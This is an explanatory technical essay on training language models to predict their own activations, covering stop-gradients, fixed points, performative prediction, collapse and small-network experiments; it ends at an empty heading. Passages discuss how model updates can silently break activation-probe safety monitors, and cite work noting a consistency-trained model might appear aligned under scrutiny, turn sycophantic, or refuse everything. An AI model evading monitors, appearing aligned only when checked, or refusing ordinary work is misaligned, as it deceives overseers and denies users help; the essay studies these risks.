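# Moving targets when a model learns to predict its own activations

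## How training changes the states a model is learning to predict

Self-prediction training teaches a neural network to predict or describe its own internal states, the numbers it computes between input and output. These states depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes, so the right answer can shift while the network is learning it.

Suppose engineers show a 32-layer language model the sentence "The flight to Tokyo was late" and train it to say which concept is active at layer 20. The correct answer is "city names", but the model answers "weather", so the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make "city names" more likely. Some of those weights are in layers 1 to 20 and also help compute the layer 20 state, so the same sentence now produces a slightly different state there. One adjustment rarely matters, but after ten thousand, the part of the state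 that used to respond to cities may respond to something broader, such as travel. Answers recorded before training would then be wrong for the model trained on them.

### Activations, updates, adapters and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer uses the stream to compute a new vector and adds it back in, so the stream after any layer is the original token vector plus everything added so far. An activation is the vector at one layer for one input. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it holds 4,096 numbers per token.

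A "concept" in this setting usually means a direction in that space. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) score how active a direction v is by the inner product ⟨h, v⟩, which measures how far the activation h points along v. If the score is high on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a fair description of v is "city names". To produce many such descriptions, they run the model on many texts, use a second language model to predict how strongly v would respond to each token if a candidate description were true, and keep the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real scores. A training label of this kind is a measurement of one particular set of weights, so checking whether it still holds after the weights change requires a new measurement.

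Training compares the model's output with the label and condenses the error into a single number, the loss. The gradient lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and an update moves every weight a little way against it: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and η for the step size. The gradient reaches every trainable weight that influences the answer. An answer about layer 20 leaves the model at the top of the stack, so the layers below 20 get their share of the update too. (Weights above layer 20 cannot change the state at layer 20 for a fixed text, since computation only runs upwards. Engineers who trained only those upper layers would hold this one target still, though not the states higher up.)

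Some experiments train a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it, so that a layer that used to compute W₀x now computes W₀x + BAx. On GPT-3, this cut the stored result of fine-tuning from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The model's activations still change during training, even though its original weights are frozen. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first, but once B changes, BAx alters what the layer adds to the residual stream. Removing the adapter restores the original model and its activations.

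A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to read one property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), a weighted sum of the activation's numbers converted to a probability, such as the probability that a request is harmful. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, which take a reading without influencing what they measure. To ensure that training the probe doesn't change the model, a programmer can block the gradient of the probe's loss before it reaches the model. This operation is called a stop-gradient, and it makes the update treat a quantity as a constant even though it depends on the weights.

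### Three ways the target moves

We can see most of what happens in a network with two weights, w and u. Its input is 1, its activation is a = w, and its prediction of that activation is p = u·a. The weights start at w = 2 and u = 0.5, so the network predicts 1 when its activation is 2. The self-prediction loss is (p − a)², and the step size is 0.1.

If the gradient flows into both p and a, one update moves u to 0.9 and w to 1.9. The prediction improves to 1.71, but the activation also falls from 2 to 1.9. The loss pulls the activation towards the prediction because moving either one towards the other reduces the error. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) added a loss of this form to the ordinary training of image and text classifiers. They point out that the prediction and the activation both depend on the weights, so there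 is no prior reason to expect the optimiser to adjust one rather than the other. In the extreme case, w = 0 makes the loss zero for any u. The activation is then perfectly predictable but carries no information, an outcome known as collapse.

With a stop-gradient on the target, the update treats a as the constant 2. Again u moves to 0.9, but w moves *up*, to 2.1. Increasing w raises the prediction, which reduces the loss against the fixed target, but it also raises the activation. The target therefore moves even though no gradient flows through it, because it shares a weight with the prediction. In a larger network the activation shifts, to a first approximation, by −2η G Hᵀ(p − a), where the matrices G and H contain the derivatives of the activation and the prediction with respect to each weight. The shift is zero if no weight affects both.

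When a language model learns to describe its states in words, the label is usually text from an outside procedure, and no gradient passes through it. Training therefore doesn't directly pull the states toward the model's predictions, but it still changes them as a side effect.

Training that has nothing to do with self-description also moves the target. Old labels can become false as developers teach a model to chat, write code or refuse dangerous requests. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to explain their own answers while also training them on real user conversations, empathetic dialogue that makes models more sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user), generic web text, or harmful requests paired with refusals. Behaviour shifted in all four mixtures, even though a term in the loss penalised such shifts. Their labels describe behaviour, but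 labels that describe activations can go out of date in the same way.

### Four training designs

Belinda Li, an MIT researcher and co-author of both papers on trained self-explanation, has given the problem its plainest statement. Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, puts it first in a list of open problems for the field. Training a model to explain itself means that "the underlying labels are constantly shifting", since the model's behaviour may change until the original explanations no longer fit. Li sees three options: regenerate the labels on the fly, regenerate them from time to time, or train on the original ones and hope that behaviour does not shift too far. (A copy of the essay on an MIT website carries the date 5 February 2024. This is a slip: the essay's own citation entry gives February 2026, and Li's LessWrong post of it dates from 9 February 2026.)

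Researchers can also exclude the target from training or do without separate labels. There are four designs in total if regeneration counts as one, however often it happens.

The cleanest solution is to describe a frozen copy. Engineers save a copy of the model and train a separate explainer, often a second copy, to describe it. The saved copy is never updated, so all three kinds of movement disappear. Li and colleagues use this approach, as do natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, two tools for turning activations into text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes both tools as fine-tuned from copies of the model whose activations they read. The second model need not take much extra memory. If the explainer is trained as a LoRA adapter, switching the adapter off gives back the frozen copy. The main drawback is that the trained explainer is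 no longer the model it describes. Li and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but argue that explaining pretrained models is more useful than insisting on the strict notion. That is a good argument for a developer who deploys the original model and uses the explainer as a tool for studying it, but a weaker one for a developer who wants the deployed model to report on itself.

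Training the model itself on its original labels requires no new labelling, and text labels put no direct pressure on the states being predicted. But side effects and other training can still change those states, so a label that was true of an earlier version of the model may no longer be true of the current one. Guo and colleagues measured how much the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, changed during such training. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. Then they counted the questions on which the model still gave the same pair of answers, with and without the hint, as before training. The share fell to about 54%, with a sharp drop in the first 1,000 steps. When they added a penalty for departing from the original model's answers, the share levelled off near 86%, but such a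 penalty can also hold back wanted changes. How much outdated labels harm the resulting descriptions has to be measured separately.

Regenerating labels keeps them accurate as the model changes, but the computation required depends on the label. A new activation takes one forward pass (a single run of the model from input to output), and a new hint label takes two answers from the model. For feature descriptions of the kind Li and colleagues use, each direction requires running the model over many texts and searching through candidate descriptions, which is hard to imagine doing at every training step. Guo and colleagues did relabel at every step in one experiment on the hint questions. The model's answers there matched the original model's on only about half the questions, despite the penalty, so relabelling had to account for a large change in behaviour. (The experiment deliberately included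 false labels, but the match stayed roughly the same whatever their share.) If relabelling is less frequent, the labels become outdated between refreshes, and even a label made at every step describes the model as it was just before the update.

Using the current activation as the target, with a stop-gradient, follows the same design because each forward pass produces a new label. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a language model this way to predict its own next hidden state, and reports that the stop-gradient was essential for high accuracy on tasks such as the number puzzle Countdown. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) also uses a stop-gradient, specifically to prevent collapse.

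Finally, engineers can let gradients flow into both the prediction and the target, as Premakumar and colleagues did. This needs no labels or second model, only some extra outputs and one more term in the loss. The target is never out of date, because it comes from the same forward pass as the prediction. But it still moves in all three ways during training. The shared weights shift, the network's ordinary training continues, and the prediction loss now changes the activations directly. Premakumar and colleagues regard that last effect as a benefit, because by their measures it made the networks simpler. However, a network can also become more predictable by discarding information it should have kept.

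### Probes as second readers

Changes in a model's activations may matter to whoever monitors the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how probes began as diagnostics for frozen models and later became safety monitors. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe with about 350,000 parameters to activations from a frozen version of Beam, a large language model. The probe reads Beam's activations at every token and flags misuse for cyberattacks while Beam is still generating text. If Beam's developers then trained it to describe its own states, the probe and the self-descriptions would both depend on the same activations, which would change during training.

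Training keeps correcting the explainer as those vectors move, but a probe stays fixed until somebody refits it. A probe can stop working even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes, so if it is rotated and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. But a probe with weights w now computes w·Rh instead of w·h, where R is the rotation, and its score may be useless. A new probe with weights Rw recovers the old score, since (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. The property is still decodable, meaning that a newly fitted probe can read it, and only its encoding has drifted. Real training will not produce such a neat rotation, but the example shows that a penalty on changed answers, like the one Guo and colleagues used, cannot by itself protect a probe. Duan (2026),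 in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls deployed models "moving targets" because developers fine-tune and compress them while the monitor stays fixed.

Even the frozen-copy design protects a probe only if the developer deploys the frozen copy. If the developer deploys the explainer instead, the old probe can fail even if every training label stayed true, because the activations it now reads come from changed weights. Regenerating the labels doesn't help the probe, since it corrects only the explainer. When gradients flow into the target, the effect on the probe is hard to predict. Training the activations to be more predictable might make a property easier to detect, or it might erase the detail the probe relied on, in which case refitting the probe would not recover it.

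## Theory: fixed points, stability and collapse

Let p be a model's prediction of its own state, and let T(p) be the model's state after it has been trained to make that prediction. If p = T(p), the prediction is a fixed point, so the trained model outputs p and its measured state is also p. Otherwise, the model has learned a prediction that was true only of an earlier version of itself.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports this gap in language models. Fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so after one round a model could be accurately predicting how it used to act. The paper calls this "a fixed-point problem". One round starts by measuring the model's state s, then trains the model to report s, which leaves it in state T(s). That state may differ from s.

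(T is a simplification. It treats the state as a function of the prediction alone, whereas a real network's state depends on all its weights, and two training runs could reach the same prediction with different states. The map is useful for seeing what can go wrong, less so for forecasting numbers.)

### When a true self-prediction exists

Suppose the state is one number between 0 and 1, and T is continuous, so that a small change in the prediction never makes the state jump. At p = 0 the state can't be below the prediction, and at p = 1 the state can't be above it, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to vectors by guaranteeing a fixed point for every continuous map from a compact convex set into itself. Here, "compact" means that the set is bounded and includes its own edges, and "convex" means that the straight line between any two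 of its points stays inside it. If each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation always stays within fixed limits, the possible activations form such a set.

Continuity alone does not guarantee a fixed point. For example, T(p) = p + 1 is continuous on the unbounded real line, but the state is always one more than the prediction. Even where the theorem applies, it does not establish how many fixed points there are, whether training finds one, or whether a model at a fixed point is useful.

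A yes/no report may have no fixed point. Suppose a model is asked whether a feature is active while it answers, but producing "yes" switches the feature off and producing "no" switches it on. Then T(yes) = no and T(no) = yes, so neither answer is true. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because the set {yes, no} contains nothing between its two points and so isn't convex. A graded report would solve the problem if the feature were also graded. For example, if the feature's strength is 1 − p when the model reports p, then "0.5" is a true report. Randomising the answer helps less. A model that says "yes" half the time will have the feature active half the time, so the frequencies match, but every answer is still false.

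Retraining may also never settle if the outcome is discontinuous in the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the prediction can take any value from 0 to 1, but the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

### How often to relabel, and where gradients should flow

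A fixed point is of little use if training moves away from it. In the simplest case, the state depends linearly on the prediction p, so T(p) = c + kp, where c is the state when the model predicts 0 and k is how far the state moves when the prediction rises by 1. With c = 1, the fixed point is 1/(1 − k).

Engineers could look for the fixed point by full relabelling, which means measuring the state, training the model until it predicts that value exactly, and then measuring again. They could instead measure after every update and move the prediction a fifth of the way towards the current state. Stop-gradient training does this with the loss ½(p − T(p))² and a step size of 0.2, where p is the prediction and T(p) is the state that results from it. They could also keep that loss and step size but let the gradient flow through T as well. The table shows the first three predictions for each method,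 starting from 0.

| k | Fixed point | Full relabelling | Small stop-gradient steps | Gradients through the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 (converges) | 0.2, 0.38, 0.54 (converges) | 0.1, 0.20, 0.29 (converges) |
| −1.5 | 0.4 | 1, −0.5, 1.75 (diverges) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 (converges) | 0.5, 0.38, 0.41 (converges) |
| 1.5 | −2 | 1, 2.5, 4.75 (diverges) | 0.2, 0.42, 0.66 (diverges) | −0.1, −0.20, −0.29 (converges) |

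At k = 0.5, the state moves half as far as the prediction does, and all the methods work. Full relabelling is the fastest, since each round halves the remaining distance to the fixed point at 2.

At k = −1.5, a change in the prediction moves the state 1.5 times as far in the opposite direction, so full relabelling overshoots by more each time. Small steps avoid this because the engineers measure the state again before the prediction has moved too far. If the model takes n steps of size 0.2 towards a stored label, it covers 1 − 0.8ⁿ of the distance, and the process settles only if that share stays below 0.8. Refreshing the labels every seven steps is barely often enough, and every eight steps is too seldom. Fitting each set of labels more thoroughly can therefore make the process less stable, which one would not expect from ordinary supervised training.

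Stale labels can even help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the scalar example with k = −1.5, if the engineers train fully on the average of the last two labels, the older label damps the overshoot, and the predictions go 1, 0.25, 0.06, 0.77, 0.38 and oscillate in towards 0.4.

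No such schedule helps at k = 1.5, because the state now moves in the same direction as the prediction, but faster. At a prediction of 0 the state is 1, so the gap is 1. Raising the prediction to 0.2 raises the state to 1.3, and the gap grows to 1.1. Every step towards the current state widens the gap, however small the step and however recently the label was computed. Gradients through the target instead lower the prediction to −0.1, away from the state. This lowers the state to 0.85, so the gap shrinks to 0.95, and further steps gradually bring the prediction down to −2.

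Frequent relabelling therefore prevents overshoot but not runaway. When the state has many components, the eigenvalues of T's matrix of derivatives replace k. Near a fixed point, full relabelling converges if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, and small enough stop-gradient steps converge if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. Engineers could roughly estimate k before choosing a schedule by training two copies of a model on slightly different labels and measuring how far apart their states end up.

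However, the example makes gradients through the target look better than they are. Because c and k were constants, training could change the state only by changing p. In a network, training can also change c and k, and collapse comes from those changes.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues developed their theory for predictions about people. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. The model is performatively stable if θ gives the lowest possible loss on D(θ), so that retraining on that data would return the same model. This is the same fixed-point condition, applied to weights instead of a single prediction.

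Their main theorem concerns full relabelling and needs three assumptions. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the weights, meaning that its curvature is at least γ in every direction. It must also be β-jointly smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the weights or the data do. Finally, D must be ε-sensitive, meaning that moving the weights by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the work needed to reshape one heap of probability into another. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

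In the proof, strong convexity keeps each retrained model close to the best one for its data, while the shift in the data moves that best model. If the first effect is stronger, models retrained from any two starting points get closer with every round. In the scalar example, β = γ = 1 and ε = |k|, so the condition is |k| < 1, the same range in which full relabelling worked.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one assumption is violated. With the loss βyθ, which is convex but not strongly convex, and an outcome y = εθ, the retrained weight flips between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Their theorem for small gradient steps is stricter than necessary. It would require |k| < ½ at best in the scalar example, although small steps also converge at k = −1.5. This is because ε measures how far the data move but not in which direction, and the direction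 distinguishes overshoot from runaway.

A stable model need not be the one with the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For example, the chance of heads might be 0.7 + 0.2θ when the model forecasts 0.5 + θ.

The stable forecast is 0.75, which is accurate because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 0.83, even though it is inaccurate and the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the squared error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

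The same choice arises in self-prediction. Stop-gradient training aims for the stable point, where the report is true. Training with gradients through the target aims for the lowest loss, and if the state is noisy, it will make the report somewhat less accurate to make the state more predictable. In the scalar example the two points coincide, because nothing is random and the loss can reach zero. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together if ε is small and the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable point has the highest possible loss, and retraining converges to it when ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. This is less of a problem if the goal is honest reports, because a high loss at a stable point means that the state is hard to predict, and the model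 may still be predicting it as well as it can.

Not all of these assumptions hold in a deep network. Strong convexity fails because a strongly convex loss has a single minimum, whereas the rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues describe turns any minimum of a transformer's loss into another that is equally good. Joint smoothness also fails if the weights can grow without limit, because the gradient for one layer contains the weights of the others, though it may hold in the region that training visits. A finite ε probably exists in that region too, but without strong convexity γ = 0, so no positive ε can satisfy ε < γ/β. Targets from a frozen copy do not change as the model trains, so ε = 0 and the problem is ordinary supervised learning, outside this theory.

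*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, restates the theorem and notes that if any assumption fails, retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge, though it still may. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) offers a more promising starting point by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions, however the network computes them. This setup works reasonably well for a model that reports on its own behaviour, since rotating the residual stream changes neither the report nor the behaviour. It is a poor fit for activations, because the same rotation changes them while leaving the report the same.

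### Collapse, and how a predictor and a stop-gradient avoid it

Collapse is a useless fixed point where the activation is the same vector for every input, so a predictor can reach zero error by learning that vector. Gradients through the target push the model towards collapse.

Most of what researchers know about avoiding collapse comes from image models that learn without labels. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which takes two distorted crops of one photograph, passes each through a network, and trains a small extra network, the predictor, to predict one crop's representation from the other's. The gradient flows only into the predicting side. The target comes from a second network whose weights are a slow running average of the first network's. A linear probe trained on BYOL's representations sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories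 with 74.3% accuracy.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the running average, so both crops pass through the same weights, and called the result SimSiam. Its probe accuracy reached 67.7% after a shorter training run. When they also removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 0.1%, chance level. The loss quickly reached its lowest possible value and the spread of the outputs across images fell to zero, so the failure was collapse rather than just unstable training.

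Removing the predictor also caused collapse, even with the stop-gradient in place. Chen and He explain that each crop in their method predicts the other, so without a predictor the two stop-gradient terms add up to exactly half the full gradient. The stop-gradient then only slows training. To prevent collapse, something has to make the predicting side different from the target side.

Grill and colleagues suggest how the stop-gradient helps prevent collapse. If the predictor is always the best possible one, the remaining error is the variation in the target that the online representation (the predicting side) can't account for. Discarding information from the online representation can never reduce that error, so minimizing it doesn't push that representation towards collapse. Making the target constant would eliminate the error, but the stop-gradient blocks the gradient that would push the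 target that way.

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) derives equations for this in a linear network. If gradients flow into the target, the weights W that produce the representation obey dW/dt = −HW, where the matrix H never has negative eigenvalues. If the smallest eigenvalue of H also stays above some positive number, W shrinks to zero. The same happens without a predictor.

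That condition on H matters for self-prediction. H stays positive because the two crops differ at random or because of weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. With neither, the pull toward collapse can stop early. If gradients flow everywhere and the steps are small, the two-weight network described earlier, which started at w = 2 and u = 0.5, settles at u = 1 and w ≈ 1.94. Its prediction is then exact, so nothing pushes the activation down further. A network that can predict its own activation perfectly is therefore in less danger of collapse than one whose target contains something it can't predict.

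Tian and colleagues show that, with the stop-gradient in place, each direction of the representation eventually follows its own equation. If u is the predictor's strength in that direction, σ² the random variation between crops and η the weight decay, then du/dt = u²[1 − (1 + σ²)u] − ηu. For σ² = 1 and η = 0.1, the equation has stable fixed points at 0, which is collapse, and at about 0.36, with an unstable one at about 0.14 between them. The stop-gradient therefore leaves collapse possible but adds a stable alternative, which a direction reaches if its starting weights put u above 0.14. If η exceeds 0.125, only the collapsed fixed point remains.

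### Self-prediction over time

In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) study an agent that predicts its own *next* internal representation as it moves through an environment. This is a closer analogy for a network that predicts its own states than crops of a photograph are. Let Φ be the matrix that turns each state of the environment into k numbers. They prove that ΦᵀΦ stays constant during training if the predictor is always optimal, the target has a stop-gradient, and the steps are infinitely small.

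An optimal linear predictor leaves an error that is uncorrelated with its inputs, because any remaining correlation could be used to reduce the error. The update to Φ is built from that error, so it is at right angles to the columns of Φ, which means ΦᵀΦ̇ = 0. The columns can rotate together, but they keep their lengths and the angles between them, so columns that start out different can never merge.

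If transitions between states are symmetric and all states are equally common, the representation rotates towards the directions that carry the most information about what happens next. It may not reach them. In an example with only two states, some starting points never lead to the most informative direction.

The theorem guarantees only that a representation keeps its number of independent directions, not that those directions keep encoding any particular property. A representation could rotate and stop encoding something a probe was reading without collapsing in this sense.

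Tang and colleagues tested the assumptions on randomly generated environments with 20 states. Two columns that started at right angles stayed nearly perpendicular when the steps were very small, but began to line up when the researchers let gradients into the target or added noise to the predictor. Larger steps also caused partial collapse. Real training has finite steps and an imperfect predictor, so its protection against collapse is weaker.

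This result is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that an optimal predictor works badly, though the two appear to conflict. When Tian and colleagues computed an optimal predictor directly at every step for BYOL on the STL-10 image set, the probe reached only about 41%, against 74–75% with a predictor trained in the usual way. In their equations, the faster the predictor learns, the less the representation changes in size, and in the limit its size doesn't change at all, which is what Tang and colleagues prove. This protects a representation that starts at a good size, but prevents one that starts small from growing as it needs to.

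Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) show in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that, for a linear model with weight decay, training with full gradients collapses the representation. Their proof doesn't need Tian and colleagues' extra assumptions. They also use Brouwer's theorem to show that training with a stop-gradient has equilibria in which the representation keeps its full rank, for almost any data and weak enough weight decay. These equilibria are generally stable, so a network that gets close to one will stay there and won't collapse with longer training.

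They also prove a conjecture by Grill and colleagues: stop-gradient training doesn't minimise any smooth function at all. A falling loss is therefore no evidence of progress, and a rising one is no evidence of failure. In their experiment on video, the loss was lowest early on, while the accuracy of a classifier fitted to the representation kept improving for some time afterwards. The weights were still moving after 300,000 steps. (They kept the learning rate constant, which by itself keeps weights jittering, so this is weak evidence that the process would never settle.)

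### What a slowly updated target adds

BYOL updates the target's weights ξ as a running average of the weights being trained, θ, using the rule ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ, where τ starts at 0.996. At first, the target therefore moves 0.4% of the way towards the current weights at each step. Reinforcement learning has long used similar target networks to stabilize training.

In the scalar example, a slow target has the same effect as small steps. Suppose the engineers let the model fit each label completely, but move the label only a fifth of the way towards the newly measured state. At k = −1.5 the labels go 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, as before. At k = 1.5 they still diverge. A slow target changes how the process approaches a fixed point but doesn't move the fixed points, and Ponce and colleagues prove the same for their linear networks.

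A slow target affects which fixed point training reaches. In 10,000 random trials with one-dimensional inputs, Ponce and colleagues found that training always converged and avoided collapse in 92.8% of runs with a slow target and 82.0% with a stop-gradient alone. Tian and colleagues describe the slow target as an automatic curriculum that sets a modest goal while the representation is small and raises it later. However, a target that moves too slowly delays training and can let more directions shrink to zero.

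Grill and colleagues thought that the slow target mainly helps by keeping the predictor close to optimal. This would explain why SimSiam works without a slow target, and why BYOL, which at first failed without one, reached 66.9% accuracy without it once they raised the predictor's learning rate tenfold. The stop-gradient and the predictor are therefore essential, while the slow target makes training more reliable.

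Freezing the target entirely is the extreme case. When Grill and colleagues trained a network to predict the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised one, the probe reached 18.8%, compared with 1.4% for the random network itself. A frozen target can't collapse, but it can't improve either, which is a serious drawback when learning a representation from scratch. This hardly matters when the aim is to describe a language model that already has a good representation.

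The proof by Ponce and colleagues that stop-gradient training minimises no smooth function also covers nonlinear networks, but the results on which fixed points exist and whether they are stable assume linear ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, makes the same reservation about frozen and slow targets, and says a proof of convergence for the general case may be possible. The image models also had no other task to keep their representations useful. A classifier or a language model uses its activations for its main task, so total collapse would sharply increase its loss on that task. Partial collapse is more likely, with the model keeping whatever the main task needs and discarding the rest.

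### Consistent language models that are no use

A form of collapse can also occur when models describe themselves in words. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency. They define this using a function φ that scores a set of a model's answers together. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. If one of the answers is about the model itself, a high score means that the model's account of its behaviour matches what it does.

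Two kinds of objective can correct a mismatch between a model's account of itself and its behaviour. Self-description objectives change the account to fit the behaviour, while self-alignment objectives change the behaviour to fit the account. In the notation above, the first moves p towards T(p) and the second moves the state towards p, so choosing between them resembles choosing where to put the stop-gradient. If an objective rewards consistency and leaves both sides free, training will make whichever change is easier.

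The easier change may be a bad one. Pres and colleagues warn of "degenerate fixed points", such as a model that becomes so cautious that it never contradicts itself. A model can get a perfect score by giving the same response every time, which is the verbal equivalent of a constant activation. It could refuse every request and say that it does, or, if φ tests whether the user's opinions sway its answers, it could answer every question with "it depends".

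They propose two safeguards. Developers can train for consistency together with the usual objectives, which reward helpful and specific answers, or add it later as a refinement, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Either one penalises the degenerate solutions. A model that refused everything, for example, would lose far more on helpfulness than it gained on consistency. But if ordinary training never tests some aspect of behaviour, the safeguards don't protect it, and a model can simplify it for the sake of consistency without penalty.

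Neither safeguard selects for good fixed points among the useful ones. Pres and colleagues cite experiments by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built for the purpose, and they concede that a model could be consistent by following a coherent but unsafe policy, such as appearing aligned under scrutiny. They still expect consistent models to be easier to oversee, because a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report a deceptive intention. That depends on φ comparing the description with what the model does, including when nothing indicates that it is being checked.

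## Experiments on small networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar and colleagues trained classifiers that, unlike BYOL and SimSiam, needed their activations for a main task as well as for self-prediction. The idea of adding self-prediction came from neuroscience, where Michael Graziano, one of the team, has proposed that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. The team expected networks to become simpler as they learned to predict themselves, because simple activations are easier to predict.

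### Classifiers with a second task

The last layer of each network had two sets of outputs: a score for each class and a prediction for each activation in a chosen target layer. The loss was

w_c·L_c + (w_s/n)·‖â − a‖²

where L_c is the classification loss, a contains the n target activations, â contains the predictions, and w_c and w_s set the weight on each task. Gradients flowed into both â and a.

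| Task | Network | Predicted activations | Values of w_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | Hidden layer | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten categories) | ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, plus a hidden layer of 2,000 units | The added layer and its input | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | Word embeddings and a hidden layer of 128 units | Hidden layer | 100, 500 |

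The team trained every variant ten times and compared it with a baseline that had no prediction task. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data) on MNIST and 500 on IMDB. The paper's text gives 150 epochs for CIFAR-10, but its plots run to 250.

### Two measures of complexity

The simpler measure is the standard deviation of the weights in the last layer. An activation has almost no effect on an output when the weight between them is near zero, so a narrow spread suggests that fewer weights matter.

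The other measure is the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which describes the shape of the loss around a trained network. Near a minimum, the region of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value has a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks, and λ is the RLCT. If a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ, which is why Premakumar and colleagues treat the RLCT as the number of dimensions a network effectively uses.

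They removed the prediction outputs before taking either measurement. In the largest MNIST network, the last layer has 5,120 weights for the ten digits and 262,144 for the predictions. If they had kept the prediction outputs, they would have been comparing networks of different shapes, and the prediction weights would have dominated the spread.

### Lower complexity, but little change in accuracy

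Self-prediction lowered both the RLCT and the spread of the weights on all three tasks. The RLCT fell further as w_s rose. The spread also fell further on IMDB and in most MNIST networks, but not on CIFAR-10. The "dose-response relationship" that Premakumar and colleagues describe on their project page therefore holds better for the RLCT than for the spread.

Accuracy hardly changed on MNIST, where the baseline was already close to 100%, and did not improve on CIFAR-10. It rose slightly on IMDB, mostly at w_s = 500. The IMDB network stores 64 numbers for each of about 100,000 words, so it could easily memorise its training reviews over 500 epochs. Many kinds of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions) might have helped as much.

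The MNIST networks with 64 and 128 units no longer learned to recognise digits well at weights (w_s) of 20 and 50, and their RLCT values were meaningless because training had not reached a minimum. The team concludes that the prediction task was too demanding for networks of that size. The failures may be partly due to the loss dividing by n, which puts more weight on each activation in a smaller layer. But this can't fully explain them, since networks with 128 units failed at w_s = 20 (0.16 per activation) while those with 256 units did not fail at w_s = 50 (0.20 per activation).

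The RLCT figures are less reliable than the trend suggests, as the paper's supplement acknowledges. Nobody can calculate the RLCT exactly for networks like these, so the team estimated it with a random walk that starts at the trained weights and stays near them. The estimate increases with the difference between the average loss along the walk and the loss at the start. The team chose the walk's settings by judging loss curves by eye. They expected a standard check to accept nearly all of the walk's steps, but the acceptance rate was relatively low. They attribute this to never reducing the step size, and say it is unclear whether reducing it would improve the estimates.

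The comparison may also be biased, because the walk measures classification loss but training minimised the combined loss. If a self-predicting network stops short of a minimum of the classification loss, the walk can move to points of lower loss, which lowers the estimate. A larger w_s would tend to leave the network further from that minimum, so this bias could make the estimate fall as w_s rises, just as a real drop in complexity would. According to the supplement, the networks with too much weight on self-prediction had not reached a minimum.

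### How self-prediction changes an activation

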